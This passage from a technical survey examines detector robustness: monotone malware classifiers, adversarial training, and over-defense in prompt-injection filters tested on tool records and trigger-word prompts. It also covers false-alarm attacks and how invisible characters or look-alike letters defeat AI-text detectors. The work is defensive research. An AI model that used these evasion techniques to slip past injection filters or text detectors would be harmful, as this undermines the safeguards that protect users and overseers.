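Instead of removing the harmless features that attackers have exploited so far, a developer can stop harmless features from lowering the score at all. A detector with this property is monotone, which means that its score cannot fall when someone adds features to an input. In the simplest version, each feature x_i is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the detector raises an alarm when

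$$\sum_i w_i x_i \geq \tau,\qquad w_i\geq 0$$

where τ is the threshold. Adding feature i changes the sum by w_i, which is never negative. In the opening example, the harmless features would be worth 0 instead of −1, and the file would still score 5 after a thousand additions.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that innocent examples still matter in training because they determine how much suspicious evidence an alarm should require. During training, the developer sets any negative weights to zero, as the Stay-Positive method does in the last layer of an image detector.

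Constraining only the last layer of a multi-layer network is not enough, because a harmless feature can still cancel a harmful one in an earlier layer. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested an Android malware detector with a non-negative last layer. An attacker who knew the model got all of the detected malware through.

Fleshman and colleagues applied the constraint to every layer. They tested two malware detectors and two spam filters against attackers who knew everything about the model and could add as much content as they liked.

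| | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion rate, ordinary | Evasion rate, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, neural network (MalConv) | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware, short byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 collection | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary spam filters failed completely after an attacker added seven words to the 2006 messages or four to the 2007 ones.

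The 0.6% in the first row should have been zero. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a filler symbol. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network learned to treat filler as weak evidence of malware. Appending anything, even random bytes, replaced some of the filler. This removed a feature and lowered the score, even though the weights were non-negative. Making the filler contribute zero to the score would fix this.

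### What the constraint costs

A monotone detector cannot use some evidence that would help it on ordinary data. The non-negative version of MalConv has a true positive rate of 89%, compared with 97% for the ordinary version, with about the same number of false alarms. But the attack gets almost all malware past the ordinary version, so the non-negative version catches more malware overall once about 9% of malware uses the attack.

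The performance loss was larger for spam. On the 2006 collection, the filter's accuracy fell by 14 points, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 97% to 91%. Users who mainly want to avoid losing real mail might reasonably prefer the ordinary filter with frequent retraining.

Results vary widely between studies. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained and tested a monotone detector on more than a million programs. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 62% of malware, about 13% less than an unrestricted detector. They describe this drop as the tradeoff for security.

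Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, found a different pattern on Android malware. The network restricted to non-negative weights and the ordinary network both missed 6.3% of malware, but the restricted one had a false positive rate of 0.75%, compared with 0.21% for the ordinary one. The restricted network stopped every additive attack, while 97% of them succeeded against the ordinary network. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, hoping to recover some accuracy, but the result was worse on every measure.

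The loss in accuracy can look small on easy data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotone detectors averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, while an ordinary network reached 99.9%. But the monotone detectors' false positive rate was just under 2%, compared with 0.07% for the ordinary network. Someone who scans millions of innocent documents would notice that gap much more than the gap in accuracy.

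### Signs of innocence that attackers can't add

A developer needs to discard only the signs of innocence that an attacker could add. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features to see which ones an attacker could easily change without breaking the malware, and they kept eight of the 13.

An attacker can easily make malware import library functions that it never uses, but removing one that it needs is harder, so an import may raise a program's malware score and must never lower it. The detector's designers dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can change those at will. Anyone can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to obtain one, so a valid signature could safely lower the score.

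That judgement can go out of date. According to Microsoft, some malware groups have impersonated registered businesses to get trusted certificates, and a variant of the LockerGoga ransomware carried a valid signature in 2019. Microsoft's monotone detectors therefore ignore certificates. An exception for one exact file is safer, because adding material to malware can't turn it into a copy of an approved program, but the exception stops working whenever the program is updated.

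Microsoft deployed its first monotone detectors in late 2018, alongside its ordinary ones. The monotone detectors caught less malware overall, as expected, but they also caught attacks that the ordinary detectors missed because attackers had added harmless features. One monotone detector was the only detector to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

Microsoft combines the scores of all its detectors, which preserves some of the accuracy that a monotone detector loses on its own. But the combination resists additive evasion only if the monotone detector's alarm can block a file by itself. Otherwise, an attacker can add harmless features until an ordinary detector's score is low enough to outweigh the alarm. If every detector can block files by itself, however, their false positives add up.

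Monotone detectors remain vulnerable to attackers who remove or disguise harmful features. An attacker can rewrite the malware or "pack" it, compressing or encrypting the code so that a scanner can't read it. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed malware to tools that run the program in a controlled environment and monitor its behavior. They argue that blocking the easiest attack is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to do more work.

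Monotone detectors may also be more exposed to false-alarm attacks. If someone inserts enough suspicious material into an innocent file, nothing else in the file can offset it. Incer and colleagues considered such attacks unlikely because attackers have less reason to get innocent programs flagged.

### Why every robust detector is monotone in some sense

Gimenez and colleagues prove that monotone detectors have a special status among defences. They start with a list of changes that an attacker can make to a program, which may include removing or replacing parts of it. P ≤ P′ means that an attacker can turn program P into program P′ using those changes. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every such P′.

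One half of the result is that a detector is robust to the listed changes if none of them can lower any feature and its score can't fall when features rise.

The other half is that any robust detector can be written in this form after suitable processing of its features. We can show this by replacing all the features with a single new one, which is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it doesn't. Because the detector is robust, no listed change can lower this feature from 1 to 0. The verdict rises with the feature, so the result is a monotone detector with the same verdicts as the original.

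The published proof ranks programs by score instead of verdict. Strictly, this requires that the listed changes never lower the score, but a detector can be robust even if they do. For example, its score could fall from 9 to 6 and still be above a threshold of 3. The version of the proof that uses verdicts avoids this problem.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the right processing, because its construction starts with a detector that is already robust. It does suggest looking for combinations of features whose values attackers can't lower. Suppose malware can open files with either of two interchangeable functions, and the detector counts how often each one appears. An attacker can lower either count by swapping one function for the other, but each swap raises the other count by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change. Incer and colleagues handled a similar case by hand, merging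 two ways of importing the same library.

Gimenez and colleagues designed a method called ERDALT to learn such combinations from examples of attacks. For each example, it records the change δ in the features, which for the swap is (−1, 1). The detector's first layer multiplies the features by a matrix L, and training pushes every entry of Lδ to be zero or more. A monotone network then computes the score. If an attacker makes several of the recorded changes, the processed features change by

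$$L(\delta_1+\dots+\delta_n)=L\delta_1+\dots+L\delta_n\geq 0$$

so the score can't fall. This guarantee requires a complete list of the possible changes, and each change must have the same effect on the features of every program. In practice the examples won't cover every attack, which is why Gimenez and colleagues call the method only "empirically" robust.

They tested it on Windows malware by running eight attacks on 200 samples that each detector had caught. The table shows the share of samples that each detector still caught under every attack.

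| Network | AUROC | Malware still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.916 | 82% |
| Monotone, no linear layer | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| Linear layer, not monotone | 0.943 | 91% |
| ERDALT (both) | 0.930 | 96% |

The monotone network without the linear layer was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Adding material to a file can lower some of the standard features it used. For example, one group of features records each character's share of the text, and adding other characters lowers that share. This is the same problem as MalConv's filler, and it is why a developer has to check the features as well as the weights.

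Gimenez and colleagues got a better result than ERDALT's by dropping every feature that a known attack had lowered and training an ordinary random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees, on the rest. Its AUROC was 0.952, and no attack succeeded. But the forest isn't monotone, so its resistance to attack isn't guaranteed. Monotone trees trained on the same features have a guarantee against the known changes, but their AUROC was only 0.867.

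### Keeping only the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues trace additive evasion to the way networks combine features. The first layer of an ordinary network gives each feature a list of numbers and adds up the lists, so harmless features can cancel harmful ones, as words do in naive Bayes. Their Android malware detector, MalSets, takes their maximum instead of their sum, which is called max-pooling.

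Each app comes with a set S of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. MalSets turns each string s into 200 numbers φ_1(s), …, φ_200(s) and keeps the largest value at each position. The last part of the detector, called the head, multiplies these by non-negative weights and adds them up:

$$r_j(S)=\max_{s\in S}\varphi_j(s),\qquad f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\,r_j(S),\qquad w_j\geq 0$$

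Adding strings can't lower a maximum, so no r_j falls, and the score f doesn't fall either. With the numbers from the opening example, the maximum of 5, −1, −1 and −1 is still 5.

Max-pooling stops additive evasion only with a monotone head. An ordinary head gives negative weights to positions that indicate innocence, so an attacker can lower the score by raising those values. The network that computes φ can still use negative weights freely, because it processes each string separately and one string can't cancel another. This is one reason MalSets loses less accuracy than networks whose weights must all be non-negative.

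Another reason is that MalSets can use strings it has never encountered. Earlier detectors usually work from a fixed list of features, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year. MalSets uses a general-purpose language model to represent any string as numbers. Using unfamiliar strings is especially important for a monotone detector, which must score an innocent app at least as high as a malicious one if the innocent app contains all of the malicious app's features. This problem affected 32% of malware with a fixed list of 10,000 strings and 3% with all strings.

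Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, about a tenth of which were malware. Every month, each detector selected 400 apps for labelling and trained on the results. The strongest attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Attacked apps can enter the training data in the last column but not in the third.

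| Detector | F1, no attack | Evasion rate | F1 under attack | F1, attacked apps used in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling with an ordinary head | 48.1 | 96.5% | 2.3 | 36.7 |
| DRMD, best earlier detector | 43.6 | 100% | 0 | 32.3 |
| DeepDrebin, an ordinary network | 37.5 | 100% | 0 | 17.4 |
| DeepDrebin, non-negative weights | 13.1 | 0% | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
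| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

MalSets is far better than earlier monotone detectors, and on clean data it beats ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison. But the monotone head lowers its score there by almost 10 points, so it isn't the most accurate. Its F1 of 38.4 is also low in absolute terms, about what a detector would get if it caught 38% of malware and 62% of its alarms were false.

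The last column makes the case for MalSets less clear-cut. Once attacked apps entered the training data, the detector with an ordinary head recovered to 36.7, nearly as good as MalSets. In a harder test, attackers kept adding code until the detector was unlikely to choose the app for labelling because it looked innocent. That detector then scored 30.3, and DRMD scored 34.1. Retraining remains a serious alternative to a monotone detector, as it was for spam filters in 2005, but depends on someone finding and labelling the attacks.

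The zeros in the evasion column follow from the design, so a better choice of additions wouldn't change them, provided that adding code never hides a string that was already there. Herzog and colleagues did not test removing or disguising strings, and they warn that an attacker could still corrupt the training data by adding malicious features to innocent apps. Max-pooling may even help an attacker who can hide strings, because at most 200 strings determine an app's score, and hiding the strongest one at any position lowers that position to the next-highest value.

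## Training on known attacks without creating false alarms

Retraining on attacks restored the effectiveness of Lowd and Meek's spam filters and made one ordinary Android malware detector perform almost as well as a monotone one. But it can make a detector flag harmless inputs that look like attacks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it is still learning and training it on the results. The developer looks for the model h that solves

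$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon}\ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the input of size at most ε, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum picks the most damaging change to each input. The outer minimum picks the model that does best on average against those changes.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between two steps:

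1. Hold the model fixed and change each training example to raise the loss as much as possible, without exceeding the limit ε.
2. Hold the changed examples fixed and adjust the model to lower its loss on them.

The developer then repeats both steps many times, because each adjustment to the model changes which attacks work best against it.

In the two-feature example, suppose attackers can lower the removable artefact *a* by up to 4. If a rule counts *a* as evidence of an attack, the first step removes *a* from a typical attack. Training therefore pushes the weight on *a* towards zero and produces the rule that uses only *b*. This rule still works when attackers remove *a*, but it flags many innocent inputs.

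The outcome also depends on which class the developer changes. In the one-score example with equally common classes, if training lowers the attacks' scores by 1 and leaves innocent inputs alone, the best threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and the detector flags more innocent inputs. If training also raises the innocent inputs' scores by 1, the threshold stays at 1.5. Changing only the attacks makes sense when innocent people have no reason to adapt, but here it has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

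### How a word becomes a trigger

With text, developers often take a simpler approach and add known attacks to the training data. This can go wrong in filters against prompt injection. A prompt injection is text meant to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's, for example by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. The filter checks text before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an injection.

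Suppose the word "ignore" appears in 30% of the attacks in the training data and 0.3% of the harmless prompts. The filter learns that the word multiplies the odds of an attack by 100. If the filter runs on a programming site where 5% of harmless prompts contain "ignore", the correct factor is only 6. Adding more attacks with the word to the training data does not correct this error.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such shortcuts to surface features that carry much more information about the label than the writer's intent does. This can't be literally true if the labels are correct, because the intent determines the label. More plausibly, the surface feature is almost as informative as intent in the training data and much easier to learn.

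Position can also become a shortcut. Injections usually come after legitimate text, so a model can learn to treat whatever comes last as an attack. Li, Yu and colleagues gave language models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An ordinary Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second.

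### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure how filters respond to trigger words. To find these words, they ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and harmless prompts, and looked for those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers narrowed the list. The model then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. A typical harmless use is asking whether it is safe to "ignore" a warning in some code.

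| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73% | 99% | 97% |
| Deepset | 66% | 95% | 92% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 14% | 43% | 49% |
| LakeraGuard | 9% | 12% | 53% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 5% | 0.3% | 28% |
| InjecGuard | 14% | 13% | 77% |

Li and Liu compare the results with random guessing, which would get 50% right. That comparison means little when every prompt in the test is harmless, because a detector that never raises an alarm would score 100%. The first column is a better comparison. ProtectAIv2 flags three times as many prompts when they contain trigger words, whereas PromptGuard flags most harmless prompts with or without them.

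Li, Yu and colleagues removed the trigger words from the three-word prompts to see how many false alarms would disappear. The false positive rate fell from 54% to 24% for ProtectAIv2 and from 11.5% to 1.7% for PromptGuard's successor. Deepset's barely changed, from 88% to 87%, so it must have been reacting to something else. Before the removal, they measured a rate of 58.5% for LakeraGuard, far above Li and Liu's 12%. The harder prompts may explain part of that gap, and LakeraGuard, a commercial product, may also have changed between the tests.

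InjecGuard, the last detector in the table, is Li and Liu's own. They first trained it on about 61,000 harmless prompts and 15,000 attacks, then added 435 attacks in formats that were rare in the data, such as spreadsheets and log files. To find words it wrongly associated with attacks, they ran it on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flagged was a likely cause of false alarms. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those words, added them to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

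| Training data | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 70% | 21% | 25% |
| With 435 more attacks | 76% | 19% | 36% |
| With 1,000 harmless prompts as well | 77% | 14% | 13% |

In the second row, adding attacks to the training data lowered the error rates on both attacks and ordinary prompts. The harm appeared only on prompts with trigger words, so a test without them would not have revealed it. Retraining from scratch also mattered, because the existing detector still flagged 32% of NotInject after further training on the new prompts.

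### Whether the remedy carries over

Li and Liu call their method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free" because it doesn't train on NotInject or any similar test set. But they generated the extra training prompts in much the same way as NotInject, using the same language model and putting one to three suspicious words in each prompt, so the detector may have learned to recognise that kind of prompt.

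Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that adding harmless look-alikes to the training data can be a very narrow remedy. They trained filters on about 27,000 prompts and tested them on two sets of harmless prompts about topics such as security and system instructions. The first set had 600 prompts written for the test, and the second had 872 from public collections of prompts and conversations. They then added 419 harmless look-alikes, similar in style to the first set, to the training data and retrained the filters.

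| Filter | Purpose-written prompts flagged, before and after | Public prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48% → 0.1% | 31% → 31% |
| DistilBERT | 48% → 1.2% | 46% → 39% |

A developer who tested only on purpose-written prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Using between 100 and 419 look-alikes made no clear difference to the results on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose those prompts for their difficult subject matter, so 31% isn't an estimate of the false positive rate in ordinary use. They didn't try adding harmless examples from the public collections, which seems the most promising remedy.

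Changing the threshold didn't help much either. The DeBERTa filter gave about a third of all the difficult harmless prompts a probability of attack above 90%, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also let through many real attacks. The filter also flagged 59% of the public prompts phrased as instructions, such as requests to play a role, compared with 25% of the other public prompts.

InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had a similar problem outside its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested it on the records that software tools return to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing a calendar or paying bills. InjecGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless records in the AgentDojo benchmark, including a message confirming a password change. Blocking those records would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because one false alarm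 is enough to stop a task.

With a threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95% of attacks on BIPIA, a collection of attacks in emails, tables and code, but only 2% on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than 1,100 examples from BIPIA. The training data also included many attacks from another collection, but as short prompts. When Liu placed that collection's attacks inside tool records, PIGuard caught 52% of those it had been trained on and 56% of the others. Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar kind of document. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, Horizon-Labs, had been trained on attacks planted in documents and tool records. At the 1% setting, it caught 82% of attacks on one benchmark and 100% on the other, and at its default threshold it flagged less than 1% of harmless records.

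Newer filters do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates below 4% for most of the filters it compares, although Granite flagged 11% of prompts with three trigger words. These rates need to be read alongside the share of attacks caught, since LlamaGuard3 raised almost no false alarms on NotInject but missed 72% of attacks. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, report lower rates of both false alarms and missed attacks after training on examples written for particular contexts. Given what happened to Shire and Kim's filters, such gains are most convincing when the harmless test prompts come from a different source than the training data.

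### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training assumes that a change smaller than ε doesn't alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) showed that when this assumption fails, a model can become too invariant, giving the same answer even after a meaningful change. Training against larger changes makes a model less sensitive to meaningless ones but can cause this fault.

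In one study of handwritten digits, researchers tested a model with a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of test images, its answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range, provided the digit was still the same. One of the researchers then edited 50 images by hand within that limit to turn them into other digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with the judges on only 12%. The guarantee held, but it made the model keep its original answer even when the edits had changed the correct one.

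A better measure of the size of a change would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. With a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of the same digit than to images of any other digit, so a program could classify it perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Training on images that had also been shifted and rotated helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse on the edited digits than an undefended model.

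That work is from 2020 and concerns digits. The later tests of prompt filters weren't designed to study the trade-off, but their false alarms look like the same fault. A few extra words can turn an attack into a question about the attack. One of Shire and Kim's filters rated a prompt 72% likely to be an attack when it only asked why a certain phrase was risky. Training a filter to catch every rewording of that phrase, without harmless examples that quote it, would probably cause more of these false alarms.

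### Setting the strength of attacks by class

A developer can also use stronger training attacks for one class than for the other. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) proposes this for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. Ordinary training favours the common classes, so the method makes stronger changes to examples from the rare classes to push the decision boundary back.

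Their theory covers two classes with the same spread, centred at equal distances on either side of zero. A linear classifier chooses the common class when w·x + b is positive, where w contains the weights and b is the bias term. If R_rare and R_common are the error rates on the two classes, then

$$\operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{rare}}-R_{\text{common}})=\operatorname{sign}(b)$$

When b is zero, the boundary lies halfway between the classes and their error rates are equal. A positive b favours the common class, so the classifier makes fewer errors on that class and more on the rare one. The same holds when an attacker can change inputs of either class by the same amount. In a detector, b serves as the threshold.

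Zhang and colleagues prove that a pair of strengths, with the larger one for the rare class, can bring b to zero, but only if the classes are far enough apart given how imbalanced they are. In the one-score example, where the means are 3 standard deviations apart, no such pair exists once the common class outnumbers the rare one by more than about three to one. Malware and prompt injections are usually much rarer than that, although developers can change the proportions in their training data.

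In practice they set the strength for class y with

$$\epsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\,\epsilon$$

where P(y) is the class's share of the data and K_y is how many times more common the largest class is. The setting α controls how much the strengths differ, and the average over all examples stays at ε. They also raise the strengths gradually from zero early in training. On a set of images in 100 classes, this raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training under attack from 13.3% to 16.3% for the rarer classes.

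Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classes, not on detectors, and the formula gives extreme strengths when one class is much smaller than the other. If attacks make up 10% of the training data and α is 0.3, innocent inputs get a strength of 0.7ε and attacks get 3.7ε. If attacks make up 0.1%, they get about 300ε. Changes that large would probably destroy whatever made the input an attack, and the detector would learn to flag inputs that are no longer attacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that too high an α made their models less robust.

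Equal error rates are also a strange goal for most detectors, because b should depend on the base rate and on how harmful each type of error is, just as the threshold does.

### Attacks that cause false alarms

If a detector has a trigger word, opponents can easily make it flag innocent inputs. Earlier false-alarm attacks on spam filters mostly worked by corrupting the training data, as when spammers filled their messages with ordinary words. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a false-alarm attack that works on a detector that has already been trained.

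The target is a website that checks posts with two programs. A classifier labels each post, for example as hate speech or not. An attack detector looks for signs that someone has altered the post to fool the classifier, and sends suspicious posts to a human moderator. The attacker can submit text and see both programs' labels and confidence scores, but not how they work.

RedHerring adds words to a post that set off the attack detector but keep the meaning roughly the same and leave the classifier's answer correct. If this happens often enough, the moderator may stop trusting the detector, or the company may drop it. Someone has tampered with the post, but the tampering doesn't cause the classifier error that the alarm is meant to catch.

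Rusert tested three attack detectors on news articles and three sets of film reviews, using up to 1,000 texts from each. The detectors' average accuracy on innocent texts fell by 39, 62 and 39 percentage points. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, by 3 to 8 points, because the attack rejected any word that would have misled them. The worst affected detector, FGWS, replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence drops. With one classifier, it flagged 18% of news texts before the attack and 68.5% afterwards. Short texts were generally easier to attack because one added word makes up a larger share of the text.

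Three people then judged whether texts had been attacked. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered to fool the classifier and 41% of RedHerring texts. This suggests that the alarms on RedHerring texts look wrong to people, but it doesn't measure how a moderator's trust changes over weeks of work.

Adversarial training helped only a little. Rusert retrained one detector on RedHerring texts, and its accuracy on newly attacked reviews rose from 3–11% to 12–16%, depending on the classifier. Rusert got much better results with a simpler defence, which ignored alarms when the classifier was more than about 90% confident. This works because ordinary attacks usually lower the classifier's confidence and RedHerring doesn't. On news texts, the FGWS detector's accuracy against RedHerring rose from 35% to 83%, while the share of ordinary attacks it caught fell from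 97% to 89%.

However, this defence lets the classifier's confidence cancel an alarm. An attacker who can fool the classifier into a confident wrong answer would get past both programs, and Rusert didn't test that. Harmless features create the same weakness in a malware detector.

### How false alarms become missed attacks

False alarms also hide real attacks when reviewers have limited time. Take the detector from earlier that screens a million inputs, catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms. Suppose its reviewers can check at most 10,890 alarms a day, which is just enough to cover them all. An opponent then sends 10,000 extra inputs designed to trigger false alarms. If the reviewers pick alarms at random, they can check only 52% of them and find about 470 of the attacks. The share of attacks stopped falls from 90% to 47%, even though the detector still flags the same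 900 attacks.

Reviewing the highest-scoring inputs first helps only if real attacks outscore the decoys, and an opponent who can see the scores can prevent that. Raising the threshold to reduce the workload also fails in this case, because it discards lower-scoring real attacks and keeps the highest-scoring decoys. Blocking every unreviewed input keeps those attacks out but also blocks about 5,000 innocent inputs a day. Limiting how many reviews one account can trigger is more useful, because it makes the opponent pay for more accounts without changing how the detector treats anyone else.

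### Choosing examples and weights

For each kind of attack added to the training data, a developer should add harmless inputs with the same words, format and position. For example, an email containing an injected instruction should be matched with a version without the instruction and another email that quotes or discusses it. As many harmless inputs as possible should come from the traffic the detector will screen, because a detector can learn to recognise invented examples without getting better at anything else.

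The strength of training attacks on the target class needs an upper limit. One test is whether the changed attacks still work: if people who review a sample can no longer tell what is malicious about them, the changes are too large. Even before that point, the developer should stop increasing the strength once the false positive rate on any group of harmless inputs exceeds its cap. A developer who mainly wants to catch more attacks and accepts more false alarms can lower the threshold instead, which is easier to undo.

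Validation results should be reported separately for each class and for the main groups within it. In Shire and Kim's experiment, F1 rose only from 0.988 to 0.989 while false alarms on the purpose-written prompts almost disappeared. F1 was also so insensitive to the threshold that the best setting ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across five training runs of the same filter. The harmless validation set should include ordinary inputs, inputs that share surface features with attacks, and the formats the detector will encounter in use. In Liu's tests, ProtectAIv2 flagged about 1% of emails and web pages but 30% of AgentDojo records and 67% of those in the second agent benchmark.

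## Testing both classes against an informed attacker

Even a well-chosen validation set shows only how a detector treats inputs that nobody has altered. A test that also covers altered inputs has five steps, and their order matters:

1. Set the threshold on clean innocent inputs that played no part in training, and check it on a second clean set.
2. Apply every alteration to innocent inputs as well as target-class ones.
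3. Keep the threshold where it was.
4. Report the true positive rate and the false positive rate after each alteration.
5. Let an attacker who knows the detector search for alterations that defeat it.

In most tests of AI-text detectors, researchers paraphrase or otherwise disguise the machine-written text, leave the human text unaltered, and report how much the AUROC changes.

### Fixing the threshold

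Shill and Nandi ran the first four steps on nine publicly available detectors and two collections of text, RAID and DetectRL. From each collection they took 1,440 human documents and 720 machine-written ones. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the documents in one half of the human set, then checked it on the other half. At its threshold, Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 held-out human documents and 531 of the 720 machine-written ones. After they inserted invisible characters into the human documents, Binoculars flagged 886 of the 1,440 at the same threshold.

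Refitting the threshold to the altered documents would have returned the false positive rate to 1% by construction. DetectRL refits the threshold for every condition, so its published results can't show a rise in false positives.

A 1% threshold set on 720 documents depends on the seven or so highest scores, so it is fairly uncertain. Shill and Nandi therefore recalculated it in each of 1,000 random resamples of the data. They also found that in two of DetectRL's ready-made datasets, a third of the records labeled human are machine-written. A perfect detector would appear to have a 33% false positive rate on those datasets, so they went back to the raw documents.

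### Altering both classes

Let S be the detector's score, H and M the clean human and machine-written documents, and H_a and M_a the same documents after alteration a. The usual test and the two-sided test are

$$\text{AUROC}_1(a)=\text{AUROC}\big(S(H),\,S(M_a)\big)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_2(a)=\text{AUROC}\big(S(H_a),\,S(M_a)\big)$$

AUROC₁ is misleading when an alteration raises every input's score. In the one-score example, where innocent inputs average 0 and attacks average 3, suppose an alteration adds 2 to every score. AUROC₁ rises from 0.983 to 0.9998, although the detector is no better at telling the classes apart. AUROC₂ correctly stays at 0.983. But a threshold of 2.33 now flags 37% of innocent inputs instead of 1%, and AUROC₂ doesn't measure that change, so the test must also report error rates at a fixed threshold.

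Shill and Nandi tested detectors against eleven alterations on RAID and seven on DetectRL, for a total of 162 pairs of detector and alteration. When they altered only the machine-generated text, AUROC₁ rose in 39 pairs, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. When they also altered the human text, no pair kept a significant gain and 93 showed a significant loss.

One detector scores a text only by its average log-probability. Invisible characters raised its AUROC₁ from 0.752 to 0.996 and its true positive rate from 21% to 95%. But its AUROC₂ was 0.576, and it flagged 98% of altered human documents, including all 1,440 on DetectRL. A developer who altered only machine-written text would have wrongly concluded that the attack made the detector nearly perfect.

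Shill and Nandi report that this alteration moved human text towards "AI" by 2.3 times the original gap between the classes, and machine-written text in the same direction by 1.4 times. That leaves about a tenth of the gap. A likely reason is that a language model soon learns to predict the repeated invisible character, and these easy predictions outweigh the evidence from the words.

Other pairs show the same pattern:

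| Detector and alteration | Clean AUROC | AUROC₁ | AUROC₂ | Machine text flagged | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, invisible characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Binoculars, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 68% | 14% |
| Lastde, look-alike letters | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 69% | 71% |
| RADAR, translation into another language and back | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 43% | 37% |

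The 98% false positive rate measures how easily someone could frame a writer. It is a poor estimate of the false alarm rate in ordinary use, because the invisible characters broke up every three-letter sequence in the original text, which no honest writer would do by accident. In the paraphrase and translation rows, software chose the final wording, so whether flagging that text is a mistake depends on what the institution forbids. The nine detectors also don't include the leading commercial products, which did much better on unaltered formal writing.

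Improving a detector on clean text can make it much more likely to flag human documents that an attacker has altered. Fast-DetectGPT gets its probabilities from a separate language model, called its backbone. When Shill and Nandi replaced the GPT-Neo backbone with a stronger pair of Falcon models, the detector's AUROC on clean RAID text rose from 0.828 to 0.854, but the share of human documents it flagged after invisible characters were inserted rose from 2% to 99.9%. They conclude that a stronger detector is more prone to false accusations, but their other results don't support a general rule. When letters were replaced with look-alikes, the detector flagged 70% of human documents with the small GPT-2 backbone and 1% with the larger GPT-Neo. The difference probably depends on how each language model handles unusual characters, which a developer can't predict from clean text.

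Shortening texts to 50 words, which is also an alteration, raised RADAR's true positive rate from 24% to 74%, but RADAR also flagged 61% of human texts of that length. The choice of generator affected eight of the nine detectors more than the alterations did. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on text from ChatGPT but 0.430 on text from MPT, an older model, when MPT picked its words with some randomness. An average over generators therefore depends heavily on which ones the tester included.

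### What cleaning the input repairs

Some of these attacks are easy to undo before running the detector. Shill and Nandi deleted invisible characters, used a table of 47 pairs to turn look-alike letters back into ordinary ones, and then applied a standard Unicode conversion that gives equivalent characters a single form. This exactly restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters. The log-probability detector's false positive rate on them fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. Collapsing repeated spaces undid another attack, bringing true positive rates back to at least 90% of their level without the attack.

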